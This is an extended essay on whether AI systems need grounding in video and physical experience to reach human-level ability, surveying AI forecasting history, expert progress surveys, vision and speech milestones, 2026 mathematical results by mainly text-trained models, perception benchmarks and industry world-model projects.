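This fits the version of the claim in which seeing lets a system reach the same level with less text. Children have to learn from relatively few words, whereas the companies that build the largest models have trillions, at least in widely spoken languages.

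The oldest direct test of whether pictures help a language model learn about the physical world is discouraging, though one would expect them to help most there. *Does Vision-and-Language Pretraining Improve Lexical Grounding?* (Tian Yun, Chen Sun and Ellie Pavlick, 2021) compared two models trained on text together with pictures or video against matching models trained on text alone. One was VideoBERT, which Google had trained on cooking videos and transcripts of their narration, so it is close to what the video route proposes. The models trained with vision did not do significantly better on the tests, which used only language and included questions about physical common sense.

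*Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*, a 2025 study by Yulu Qin, Dheeraj Varghese and colleagues, compared language models with versions of the same models that had received further training on pictures. The versions trained on pictures were often more accurate on written questions that required knowing what kind of thing something is, for example that a cat is an animal. But when the researchers tested the knowledge itself, they found about the same amount in both versions. Training on pictures seemed to make a model better at using what it had already learned from text.

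Whether other kinds of data help a language model may depend on the model's size. In 2023, Armen Aghajanyan and colleagues at Meta trained models on mixtures of text, images, speech and code for *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*. In small models, different kinds of data tended to compete for the network's limited capacity. In large ones they began to help each other, and a model with 30 billion connections trained on both speech and text beat models of the same size trained on either alone. BabyLM's models are thousands of times smaller than today's commercial ones, so they may be too small to benefit in this way. If so, we can learn little from them about whether video would help a model already trained on text from across the internet.

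None of the results in this group shows that vision adds nothing to knowledge of the physical world, because they test that knowledge with written questions, which text has a good chance of covering. Written tests seldom include things people rarely describe, such as how far a full cup can tilt before it spills. Training on video clearly helps when the task itself involves a scene. V-JEPA 2-AC could pick up a cup after learning mostly from video, and no amount of training text could have taught it where the cup was. A model that gains nothing in grammar and little on written quizzes from visual training may still have learned a good deal that those quizzes cannot detect.

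## The objection from decades of slow progress

Video might teach a machine things that text cannot, but the work could take too long to be a good bet. This route requires computer vision, speech recognition and language understanding, combined in one system. Researchers had worked on all three since at least the 1960s, and by 2012 none was close to human ability. If each is a century away, a system that needs all three is at least a century away, and combining them will take extra time.

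The objection is about the pace of progress, so it can't show that the route is impossible. It assumes that progress over the next decades will be about as fast as it was over the last ones, and that the parts advance separately, so that a gain in one does little for the rest.

### The record up to 2012

In July 1966, the mathematician Seymour Papert planned a vision project for the summer workers at MIT's artificial intelligence group. *The Summer Vision Project* (Papert, 1966) describes programs that would divide a picture into likely objects, likely background and "chaos", then describe the shape and surface of each region, and finally name the objects by matching them with a list of known ones. Papert's stated aim was to build "a significant part of a visual system", though people often retell the project as a plan to solve vision in one summer. But machines could not name objects in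 ordinary photographs about as well as people until the mid-2010s, nearly fifty years later.

John Pierce attacked speech recognition in 1969, partly because he thought that the field attracted funds for its glamour and that its researchers behaved more like mad inventors than scientists. He also had a serious argument, which 古井 (2015) summarises in *Whither Speech Recognition?*, a retrospective by the speech researcher Sadaoki Furui that borrows the title of Pierce's letter. Pierce argued that people hear very little of what others say to them and fill in the rest from memory. On a noisy train, for example, a native English speaker can follow a conversation that a fluent foreigner cannot. He concluded that a machine could not transcribe general speech without a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language. Pierce granted that programs could recognise about 95% of words from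 a small vocabulary and a few speakers, but saw no economic use for that. Bell Labs stopped its speech research and resumed it only some years later.

SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at MIT between 1968 and 1970, was the great success of the period. A user typed English sentences about coloured blocks, pyramids and a box on a simulated table, and the program moved the blocks and answered questions. Told to grasp "the pyramid" when there were several, it replied that it didn't know which one the user meant. It could explain that it had moved a block to clear the top of another. It could also learn from a typed definition that a "steeple" is a stack of two green cubes and a pyramid, then build one. *An Interview with Terry A. Winograd* (Vendelø, 2002) describes how the program's parser, dictionary, system for meaning, and component for solving problems and drawing deductions worked together.

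SHRDLU was an early example of grounding in a loose sense, because its words were connected to objects and actions. But Winograd had supplied its whole world as data, so the program never had to find a block in a picture or move a real robot arm. Its vocabulary was small, and someone had written rules for every word. Extending it to a kitchen would have meant writing down everything a cook knows about butter, eggs and heat, which is the work that learning from video is supposed to avoid.

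Even within its own world, SHRDLU was less general than it looked. Winograd (1991), in *Oral history interview with Terry Allen Winograd*, said he had worked through the sample dialogue line by line. A question close to one in the dialogue would probably get an answer, but nobody tried to make the program good enough to hand to a stranger. He said the pressure was to have something to demonstrate, and he compared the results to "Potemkin villages".

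In 1973 the British mathematician James Lighthill reviewed artificial intelligence for the Science Research Council, which funded much of the country's university research. He concluded that the field had fallen far short of its promises and blamed the "combinatorial explosion". A program that chooses among ten moves at each step has a hundred sequences to consider after two steps and ten billion after ten. Methods that worked on a table of blocks therefore became unworkable in a larger world. Britain withdrew support for AI at most of its universities.

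### Moravec's paradox

The standard explanation for this record comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he observed that it is fairly easy to make a computer play draughts or take an intelligence test as well as an adult, and very hard to give it the perception and movement of a one-year-old. He argued that animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has refined those skills until they feel effortless. Abstract reasoning is recent, so people find it difficult, but it may not need much machinery. LeCun makes a similar point when he says that language turned out to be easy for machines and the real world hard.

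Moravec himself drew a hopeful conclusion from his paradox, although it seems to support the pessimists because the video route starts with exactly the skills that evolution took longest to build. In 1998 he estimated that matching the human retina would take a computer about a billion instructions a second. He pointed out that computers became much cheaper from 1960 to 1990, but researchers used the savings to buy more machines, and a typical AI program still ran at about a million instructions a second. By his account, progress in vision was slow for those thirty years because programs ran with about a thousandth of the power needed for the retina alone. He expected affordable computers to match the whole brain in the 2020s.

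### One photograph

Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford, illustrated how far there was to go in *The state of Computer Vision and AI* (2012). He used a photograph of a man standing on a set of scales while Barack Obama, behind him, puts a toe on them. *Revisiting Karpathy’s “State of Computer Vision and AI”* (Eversberg, 2024) places the scene in a locker room at the University of Texas in August 2010.

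A person gets the joke in half a second. Karpathy listed what that takes. You have to realise that some of the people in the picture are reflections in mirrors. You have to infer from the man's posture that he is standing on a set of scales, which fill only a few white pixels. You need to know that scales measure force, so a toe pressing on them adds to the reading, and that the man can't see or feel the toe. People are sensitive about their weight, so the high number is about to confuse him, and the bystanders are laughing because they know this and he doesn't. It is funnier because the person pressing on the scales is the president.

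The best vision systems of the time competed at giving a whole image a single label, and Karpathy called the state of the field "pathetic" next to this task. He rejected the argument that much more image, video and text data plus a clever learning algorithm would be enough. He thought researchers were missing many crucial pieces, including a way to get the right training data, and he suspected that a machine might need a body and years of continuous experience. His post therefore supports the objection from slow progress, but it is also an early case for something like the video route.

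Other researchers expressed similar views in interviews from 2011 and 2012. David Plaisted, a computer scientist at the University of North Carolina, said human-level intelligence is "always later than people think it will be". Paul Cohen of the University of Arizona, who studied how machines might learn words through the senses, said sixty years of AI had shown that "generality is hard, specialization is easy". He thought a machine that could read and understand would improve very fast, but that building one was still well beyond reach. But Nils Nilsson, one of the field's founders, gave even odds that machines would do 80% of human jobs by 2050, and the writer and AI researcher J. Storrs Hall gave even odds of human-level science and engineering by 2030.

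### Hanson's survey

The economist Robin Hanson, an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, tried to turn such impressions into a forecast. In *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson (2012) judged the field's progress over the 21 years between two conferences where he had presented papers. The first was the main international AI conference in 1991, and the second was a 2012 conference on uncertainty in AI. The demonstration that impressed him most was a program that wrote sentences about simple videos. Human judges rated 2,247 pairings of a video and a sentence, and found that the sentence was true in 26.7% of them and described an important event in 7.9%. Hanson thought this was good, considering how hard the problem is.

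He then asked what share of the distance from its starting point to human-level ability the field had covered in twenty years. He guessed 5% to 10%, without noticeable acceleration, and a few colleagues roughly agreed. Over the next five years he asked other experts he met the same question. At a constant speed, a field that covers a share f of the distance in 20 years needs 20/f years to cover all of it. That is 200 years at 10% and 400 years at 5%, including the 20 that have already passed.

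| Expert and year | Field | Distance covered in 20 years | Years left on a straight line | Change in pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claire Cardie, 2013 | Natural language processing | 20% | 80 | – |
| Henry Kautz, 2016 | Language | 10% | 180 | Faster in last five years |
| Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | Reasoning by analogy | 5% | 380 | None |
| Timothy Meese, 2014 | Early stages of human vision | 5% | 380 | Slower |
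| Jeff Legault, 2016 | Robotics | 5% | 380 | Faster in last five years |
| Aaron Dollar, 2014 | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Over 1,980 | Faster |
| Boi Faltings, 2013 | Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level | 0 | – |

*The answers are from Hanson's survey, and the years left are 20/f − 20. Constraint satisfaction means finding values that obey a set of rules, as in a timetable.*

*Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI*, by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, gives a median of 372 years from 2020 to human-level AI for Hanson's sample. A single answer in 2012 of 5% progress over 20 years implies the same figure, because that rate would take 400 years in total, of which 20 had passed by 2012 and another 8 by 2020.

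AI Impacts had also put a similar question to machine learning researchers in 2016. Each said how long they had worked in their area and how much of the distance to human level it had covered in that time. If an area had covered 15% of the distance in six years, the whole distance would take 40 years, with 30 remaining from 2020. Across 107 usable answers, the median was 36 years from 2020, or about 2056. The median was the same when the survey asked directly for the year by which human-level machine intelligence had an even chance of existing.

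Respondents' experience explains part of the tenfold difference between the two surveys, which used the same method. Hanson asked only people with at least twenty years in their field. In the 2016 survey, the eight people with that much experience gave a median of 142 years, while the 69 with less than ten years' experience gave a median of 24 years.

At speech recognition workshops in 1997, 2003 and 2009, Roger Moore of the University of Sheffield gave participants a list of possible future events and asked them to put a date on each one. *Progress and prospects for speech technology* (Moore, 2011) describes these surveys, and *Progress and prospects for spoken language technology* (Moore and Marxer, 2023) covers five rounds at six-year intervals. Repeating the questions can show whether the predicted dates move back as fast as time passes. If researchers in 2003 put an event six years later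 than researchers in 1997 did, then by their own estimate the field had come no closer to it.

After the 2015 round, *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology* (Moore and Marxer, 2016) reported growing confidence that some of the events would happen "at some point in the future". This was cautious, given that Microsoft claimed human parity on telephone calls in 2016. Microsoft's claim was too strong, but a field that was losing ground would have been unlikely to make it. These surveys show that people working on a problem can miss a change that has already begun.

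### Whether progress follows a straight line

Hanson's calculation assumes that a field covers the same distance every year. If the total distance covered instead doubles every five years and reaches 5% after two decades, a straight-line projection from that point would give another 380 years to reach the goal. With continued doubling, the field would go from 5% to 10%, 20%, 40% and 80%, and reach the goal in about 22 years.

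The same curve would make veterans more pessimistic than newcomers. Suppose the field is 40% of the way to its goal. A veteran who arrived twenty years ago, when it was at 2.5%, has seen it advance 37.5 points, and at that average rate the remaining 60 points would take another 32 years. A newcomer who arrived five years ago, when it was at 20%, has seen it advance 20 points, which implies another 15 years. Both are too pessimistic, since the true figure is under 7 years, but the veteran is further off because that average includes more slow years.

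In 2016, 67% of those AI Impacts surveyed did say that progress was accelerating, as did four of the nine people who answered that question for Hanson. AI Impacts acknowledged that newcomers might instead be overrating recent advances. Nor is a doubling guaranteed to continue. Extrapolation misled the optimists of 1970 as well as the pessimists of 2012. SHRDLU came after a decade of rapid gains, and *SHRDLU, understanding, anthropomorphisation and hindsight bias* argues that expecting real intelligence soon was entirely reasonable at the time.

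A better way to judge the forecast is to ask what drove past progress and whether it can continue. Between 1992 and 2012, the computing power available to AI researchers grew roughly a thousandfold. At that rate, 372 more years would multiply it by 1000 to the power 18.6, or about 10⁵⁶. A more careful estimate gives 10⁵³. Computers would hit physical limits long before that, and the human brain shows that human-level ability needs far less. So the forecast can't mean that human-level AI will arrive after inputs have grown at the past rate for another 372 years. Either progress per year must eventually fall because the inputs stop growing, or each further increase in computing power must be worth more than the answers suggested.

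A weak point of this criticism is its assumption that a lack of computing power held researchers back. If nobody knew how to write the program, a faster computer would not have helped. Karpathy's post and Plaisted's remark both fit the view that the missing piece was knowledge, and Winograd held that view too. In 2000 he told Vendelø that AI was missing basic knowledge. He expected it to come from biology, not from further work on computers, and said it might take 10, 20 or 50 years.

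The history of computer vision is the best test of the two views. *Helping robots see the big picture* describes how LeCun and others built multi-layered neural networks for images in the 1980s. "We just did not have the computers that we needed," LeCun said, and they also lacked the millions of labelled pictures. Many researchers gave up on the approach, and machine vision improved slowly until 2012. That year Geoffrey Hinton's team at the University of Toronto used graphics chips to train a larger network of the same general kind on about a million labelled photographs. Its error rate in the ImageNet competition was 16.4%, while the runner-up's was about 26%. The team had improved the method, but the core idea was more than twenty years old. In this case, at least, the main things missing had been computing power and data.

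### Whether the parts advance separately

The chance that vision, speech and language will all reach human level by some date depends heavily on whether their progress is linked. Suppose each has a 50% chance. If they are independent, the chance that all three arrive is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. If the same advance would deliver all of them, the chance is 50%.

Vision, speech and language research were close to independent for most of their history. Vision researchers designed detectors for edges and corners, speech researchers built models of sound states and pronunciation, and language researchers wrote grammars. Winograd recalled that students of the linguist Noam Chomsky would turn around and walk away when he told them he worked in MIT's AI laboratory. He also said that nobody in the laboratory mentioned statistics when he was a student.

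Speech and language research came together first. In *Fred Jelinek*, Liberman credits Jelinek, who led speech research at IBM, with persuading both fields to adopt statistical methods. Jelinek also helped establish the practice of testing rival programs on the same data. After 2012, neural networks spread from one field to the next, and in 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, a network design for translating text. Whisper, V-JEPA and today's language models all use it. Progress in one field now reaches the others within a year or two, so the slow progress of speech, language and vision when they were separate is weak evidence of how long they will take from here.

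Joining vision and language was also easier than the objection suggests, because a small extra network can connect a trained vision network to a trained language model.

Hanson's sample is even weaker evidence about the video route than it first appears. About fifteen people answered, most of whom he had met at events, and none specialized in computer vision. Meese, the "vision" entry, studies how human eyes and brains process images, so his 5% may describe only how well scientists understand human vision. No speech specialist answered either. The closest was Peter Norvig of Google, who said in 2014 that speech recognition and machine translation had gone from "not usable to usable" in twenty years. The 2016 survey had the opposite bias, because it reached only machine learning researchers and left out areas such as reasoning by analogy, which may prove necessary.

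Hanson also asked about each field as people had understood it twenty years earlier. This was reasonable, because a field can always look successful if its members redefine it around what worked. But it also means a new method that makes the old description of the field irrelevant will show up late in the answers.

### What arrived after 2012

Naming objects in photographs improved fastest. According to Karpathy's lecture slides, the best ImageNet error rate fell from 16.4% in 2012 to 11.1% in 2013 and 6.6% in 2014, against about 5.1% for a person. In 2011 Karpathy had sorted small photographs by hand to judge how well a program could do on a different test. He guessed that it would be hard to go above 80% accuracy and that 85% to 90% might be the limit. By 2015 the best systems had reached 95%, and he wrote that his prediction was "way off". That year he also published a system that wrote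 sentences about photographs.

Machines took longer to explain the picture of Obama. In March 2023 Karpathy, who had recently rejoined OpenAI, said that GPT-4 could do it. He worried that his own post might have been in the training data, which would make the test easier. Even so, the result counts against his suspicion in 2012 that a machine would need a body to understand such a scene, because GPT-4 had no body and, as far as OpenAI has disclosed, learned from text and still images. The approach he had dismissed, training a general learning algorithm on a great deal of data, worked much better than he expected.

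Progress in language departed most clearly from the straight-line forecasts. At Cardie's pace, a machine would be about a third of the way to human-level language by 2026, and at Kautz's about 15%. Systems that write working programs and mathematical proofs are hard to reconcile with either figure. The sceptics' forecasts in the later 2010s were no more accurate. *On "solving language"*, a 2016 post by a researcher at OpenAI, criticised colleagues who thought that a language model would become a good conversation partner as soon as it predicted text well enough. The researcher thought that getting machines to use language in real situations would take decades of work, and gave a game as an example. Alexa says "bloop" while Bill looks at several objects, and Bill learns that she means the cup. In the next round there is a mug but no cup, and Bill picks the mug because both are for drinking.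 This takes a model of the world, some reasoning about Alexa's intent, and the ability to learn from one example, all of which the researcher considered far from solved in any general way.

Four years later GPT-3 could learn the meaning of new words from a few examples in its prompt, and ChatGPT followed in 2022. The colleagues' view was crude, but it was a much better forecast than an estimate of decades. The post was right that conversation is only part of what people do with language. Its measure of success was an agent that could enter any real environment and help people there. No system in 2026 meets that standard if physical work is included.

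In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Ernie Davis* (2019), Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, said he would be surprised if AI matched people across the board within fifty years. He said machines lacked common sense and a way to represent what words and pictures mean, and he did not think deep learning would supply these without a major change of direction. He also set out conditions for changing his mind, saying he would be impressed by a program that could read a basic story and answer questions about it, or one that could do the same with a film. Within seven years, the methods he doubted had met the first condition and part of the second. Language models have passed the story test, and systems can answer questions about videos, though people still get far more of them right.

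Progress had also been no slower on video than on text. In 2012, Hanson's method would have given an estimate of 80 to 180 years for the text route, because that route depended on language too. The method could not have shown which route would succeed first, so it gives no reason to prefer either now.

### Where the pessimists were right

Robotic hands are the clearest case of slow progress. Dollar gave his field the lowest score of any that would matter to the video route. Eleven years later, Assran and colleagues' robot arms still took 16 seconds to plan each movement. Dollar also saw his field accelerating, and the gains from human video suggest that he was right. But robotic hands are still much further from human level than language is, as Moravec's paradox would suggest. Cohen similarly said in his interview that a narrow area of science would be easier for a machine than the common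 sense a robot needs to help at home.

Pierce was right about what speech recognition requires, and recognisers improved a great deal as they gained better knowledge of which words go together. But he was wrong to infer that a machine would first need a native speaker's intelligence. Winograd remembered heated arguments at MIT about this, and by 2000 dictation programs were up to 90% accurate without any logical understanding of what people said. Pierce's example of a noisy train remains a hard case, since recognisers still fail in noise and at a distance where a listener often copes.

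Winograd's complaint about demonstrations also still applies. A system can behave differently elsewhere than its score on a fixed set of pictures suggests. Piekniewski (2016), in *Just how close are we to solving vision?*, ran a leading ImageNet network on films he had shot in the street and in the corridors near his office, and argued that vision was far from solved despite headlines about superhuman scores. Models are much better now, but the same gap appears in V-JEPA, which scored 98% on the first intuitive physics test and near chance on the harder one.

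In 2012 Karpathy found the road ahead "long, uncertain and unclear". By October 2025 he had become more optimistic, and in *Karpathy on Dwarkesh Podcast* (2025) he considered the remaining problems difficult but solvable. But after about fifteen years of watching people make predictions and seeing how they turned out, he estimated that human-level AI was still about a decade away.

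## How far mainly text-trained systems have come

Within little more than a year of Karpathy's estimate, systems trained mainly on text solved two of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Such results are the strongest evidence against the claim that a machine must ground its language in video to reach human level.

### Theorems and long tasks

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how water and air flow. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow that obeys them can break down, with speeds that become infinite. In September 2026 OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that it can, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that on November 20 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger proof that needs no outside force.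 They also relied heavily on AI.

A proof about fluids consists of equations and inequalities, and a model can learn to work with those from textbooks and papers, without the physical experience children get from splashing in water. A system can therefore get a very long way in a physical subject through its written theory, though it might still misjudge when a full cup will spill.

On the same day, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is a claim about where a certain function can equal zero, and this governs how regularly the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. Instead of an ordinary paper, Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis,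 checked in Lean*, written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two separate tools had confirmed that it proves the standard statement, and several independent checkers had accepted it. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes another successful check, which also covered a more general version of the hypothesis.

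The boldest premise of the video route is that abstract abilities depend on the common sense a system gains by watching the world. This doesn't hold for all abstractions, because mainly text-trained systems can reason about prime numbers, which can't be filmed. It might still hold for others, such as what a promise is.

The proof came from both Claude and Alpöge, who guided the model for months with an expert's judgement. Torres notes that *Quanta Magazine* contrasted this with 377 mathematical results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

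METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tests models on work that is closer to a job than mathematics is. It uses a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and rates each one by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task that it completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the horizon of public models at up to 27 hours. It was about an hour in March 2025, and it now doubles every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase a year.

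These results are arguably more relevant than the proofs to the claim that grounding is necessary. A long software task requires a system to plan, keep track of what has changed and recover from mistakes. Following a cook through a recipe requires much the same abilities, and models seem to have acquired them without needing to learn from everyday physical activity.

The trend is more certain than the figure of 27 hours. In January, METR (2026) said it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) added the uncertainty in human times to the analysis, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But an error as large as the typical spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the 27-hour figure could be as low as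 12 or as high as 62. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports a horizon of one working week for GPT-6 Astra and other recent models, which falls within that range.

Real projects are also messier than test tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style estimates of how long a task AI can complete with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimated task lengths were 33 times those in OpenAI's data and 41 times those in Google's.

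Models still fall short on some mental work, but a lack of sight doesn't seem to be the cause. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the open-ended tasks that METR added. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Training on cooking videos seems unlikely to help with either task.

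Newsroom America, citing *MIT Technology Review*, attributes language models' success at programming and mathematics to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts. Developers can use it in both fields because a computer can check automatically whether a program runs or a proof holds. This is a better explanation than LeCun's, which is that both fields consist of fairly predictable sequences. His explanation is hard to reconcile with a proof that had escaped mathematicians for more than 160 years. Epoch AI, a research group, found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

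If progress depends on being able to check results, physical tasks are within reach in principle, because a camera can confirm that a cup is on a plate. But a robot needs time and hardware for every attempt, and a failed attempt can break the cup.

### Questions that people find easy

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), from Google, takes the opposite approach, with 544 questions that most people can answer. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions cover 20 basic skills, including counting, simple sums and following instructions. They form 136 families of four, each with one original question and three variations in wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the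 Easiest Questions*).

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models on families of closely related questions. On a single try, the best five answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly, and they got at least one answer right in every family. When a model had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the variations within a family, the same five averaged 85.8%, from a low of 80.5% to a high of 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Across all 18 models, the share of families a model got right at least once exceeded the share it got right every time by 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

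Some of this drop is simple arithmetic. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are random, it will get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time. The lower figure is still the relevant one for a system that runs unsupervised.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Letting models reason for longer helped far less with pictures than with text and symbols. Video-MME-v2 reports a matching result for videos with their subtitles removed.

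The exam was designed to expose weaknesses. The team began with embarrassing mistakes that people had shared on social media and kept a new question only if at least one of five models, some of them small, got it wrong at least once in four tries. The share of visual errors also depends on how many of the questions come with pictures. Only 24 of the 544 questions test cause and effect or everyday physics, so the exam tests little of the knowledge that watching is supposed to provide.

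*HumanSightBench* (2026) addresses the first of these problems. It established that people found its tasks easy, without regard to how models did on them. Its 2,876 questions still revealed consistent weaknesses in the models.

The gap is much wider when the answer is only implied by a scene. *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (Elorian, 2026) describes a benchmark that the AI company built with Scale AI, with 522 open-ended questions about 288 pictures and 234 short videos. One picture shows a long library shelf of law journals, and the question is whether two more white books would fit. They would fit in the existing gaps, but GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 all said no on each of three tries. All three models also got the wind direction wrong from a picture of a flag blowing towards the camera.

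| Questions about | People | Best model (GPT-6 Astra) |
|---|---|---|
| What happened before the scene or will happen next | 97.0% | 58.2% |
| What fits, what is in reach and what someone else can see | 94.9% | 53.6% |
| Intentions, attention and belonging | 89.1% | 46.1% |
| Patterns and rules that the scene implies | 89.2% | 55.6% |
| All 522 questions | 93.1% | 53.6% |

*All scores are from Elorian, October 2026.*

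These scores are rising fast. OpenAI's Sol models went from 30.0% with GPT-5.6 to 46.6% with GPT-6.1. *GestaltBench* (2026), which tests whether a viewer can combine local cues into a whole image, shows a similar gap between people and models on a small sample. Two people recognised 67% of 60 items, while three models recognised between 18% and 30%. But in one of the benchmark's 12 families of items, the best model scored 88% and people averaged 71%.

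Good tools can partly make up for weak vision. In Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), models answer 161 questions about scientific images and can write code to enlarge or measure them. One task is to estimate the molecular weight of a faint protein spot in a gel. Claude Sonnet 5.5 measured the positions of the reference bands in pixels, drew guide lines and calculated about 48.7 kilodaltons, within the correct range of 40 to 50. Grok 4.7 viewed the image 20 times and answered 50 to 70, apparently because it went by the printed label instead of the spot. The best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, got 64% of the questions right on all three tries.

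Supporters of the video route can point out that companies usually add vision to models that have already learned language, which may be why their vision remains weak. Critics can respond that the same generation of models proved theorems despite weak vision, which is hard to explain if language and reasoning have to be built on sight.

### Maps, mugs and household robots

Spatial reasoning is difficult for language models even when the task involves no pictures. *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* ("World models advance on several fronts in pursuit of artificial general intelligence"; 蒋, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained a language model on turn-by-turn directions for New York taxis. The model gave sensible routes but did very badly when it had to make a detour. It had apparently learned what routes look like without learning a usable map of the city. Today's models are far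 stronger, but the HSS scores suggest that spatial questions are still a weak point.

Housework shows the largest gap, as Moravec's paradox would predict. The Next Web reports that LeCun told his Paris audience that there were no domestic robots, and that no machine could do what a ten-year-old or even a house cat can. In ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026), the roboticist Martin Hebert of Carnegie Mellon University explains that a chatbot can't pick up a coffee mug because that requires working out the geometry of the scene, how to move the hand and what happens when it touches the mug. Hebert considers this much more complex than predicting the next word.

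Research robots can do some individual chores. Kareer and colleagues tested a robot in new homes, and even with human video in its training, it tidied a dresser only half the time, which would save an owner little work. The researchers had also chosen the chores and recorded people doing them, whereas new chores come up in a home every day.

### Separating text from everything else

None of the 2026 achievements is a clean test of text-only training, because the leading models accept images and at least some of them also trained on audio and video. Training on images probably contributed little to a proof about prime numbers, but the companies don't publish enough about their training for outsiders to check.

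The clearest example of what a text-trained system can do is DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. It processes only text and roughly matched OpenAI's o1 at competition mathematics. However, if its training text included writing produced by other models, it could have indirectly picked up some of what they had learned from pictures.

To measure how much pictures and video add to a model's abilities, a laboratory would need to train two large models from scratch with the same computing budget, one on text alone and the other on text, pictures and narrated video. It could then give both models the same written tests in mathematics, programming and everyday physics. Switching off a finished model's vision would not isolate their effect, because training on pictures has already changed the model's connections.

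The text would need careful filtering, since captions and video transcripts also describe what people see. Controlled comparisons so far have mostly found small benefits for language, but they used models far smaller than today's. Only a few companies could afford the full experiment, and they have little commercial reason to build a large model that can't process images.

### The bets on world models

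Some researchers who think text is not enough now have a great deal of money to pursue an alternative. Most say they are building a world model, but they don't agree on what that is. ABC News quotes Li calling the term one of the "most overloaded" in AI. LeCun says it is becoming a buzzword, and uses it to mean something that lets an AI agent "predict the consequences of its own actions".

LeCun's company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, is based in Paris and reportedly raised $1 billion in its first funding round. According to The Next Web, he expects the near-term uses to be industrial, such as controlling factories and engines. AMI works on JEPA, LeCun's alternative to predicting pixels. LeCun says its video models can already detect when something impossible happens on screen, but the published evidence is more mixed. V-JEPA 2, which Meta released while he worked there, scored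 only slightly above chance on IntPhys 2.

蒋 calls V-JEPA 2 the most complete public demonstration of the approach. 蒋 also quotes Randall Balestriero of Brown University, who has worked with LeCun on such models, as saying that the biggest unknown is how to tell whether the abstract information a model keeps is the useful part.

Li founded World Labs in San Francisco in April 2024 to pursue spatial intelligence, and the company raised $230 million within a few months. In an essay that ABC News quotes, Li writes that world models learn how light falls on a surface, for example, and how a garden looks from an angle no camera has captured. World Labs' Marble system turns a written prompt into a consistent three-dimensional scene. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 creates settings, such as a snowy mountain at dusk, that a user can explore for a few minutes, and it can add rain on request.

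蒋 describes Marble as essentially a generator of 3D video and Genie 3 as a video game simulator. By LeCun's definition, neither is a full world model unless an agent uses it to choose what to do. DeepMind's Dreamer 4 comes closer. It learned a model of the video game Minecraft from recordings of people playing, and it improves its decisions by trying out actions in that model. It learned to mine diamonds, which takes thousands of actions in a randomly generated landscape.

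Danijar Hafner, who led the project, expects the same technique to let robots fold laundry and stack dishes, and says the main things missing are data, computing power and deployment. This is a big step from Minecraft, whose blocks behave the same way every time, unlike wet plates and crumpled shirts.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks "world model" has come to stand for everything current AI lacks. According to 蒋, she says it is unclear what such a model should represent, and whether representing physical reality internally would produce general intelligence. She expects world models to bring real improvements, but says current AI also lacks metacognition, meaning knowledge of what it does and doesn't know. She worries that the industry will present world models as the answer to every remaining gap. Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, doubts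 that making world models bigger will be enough, because people also reason about causes and what others are thinking.

Mitchell's doubts also apply to how much these projects can show. If Dreamer 4's successors learned to fold laundry, they would show that a machine can acquire physical skill partly by watching, but not that its language depends on that skill, since none of these projects is mainly about learning words from narrated video.

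### What "human-level" includes

The date people expect for human-level AI depends on whether they count physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) excludes physical work. The institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) in April and May 2026, and defined artificial general intelligence as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90% of each job's economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

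The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. Assuming it happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

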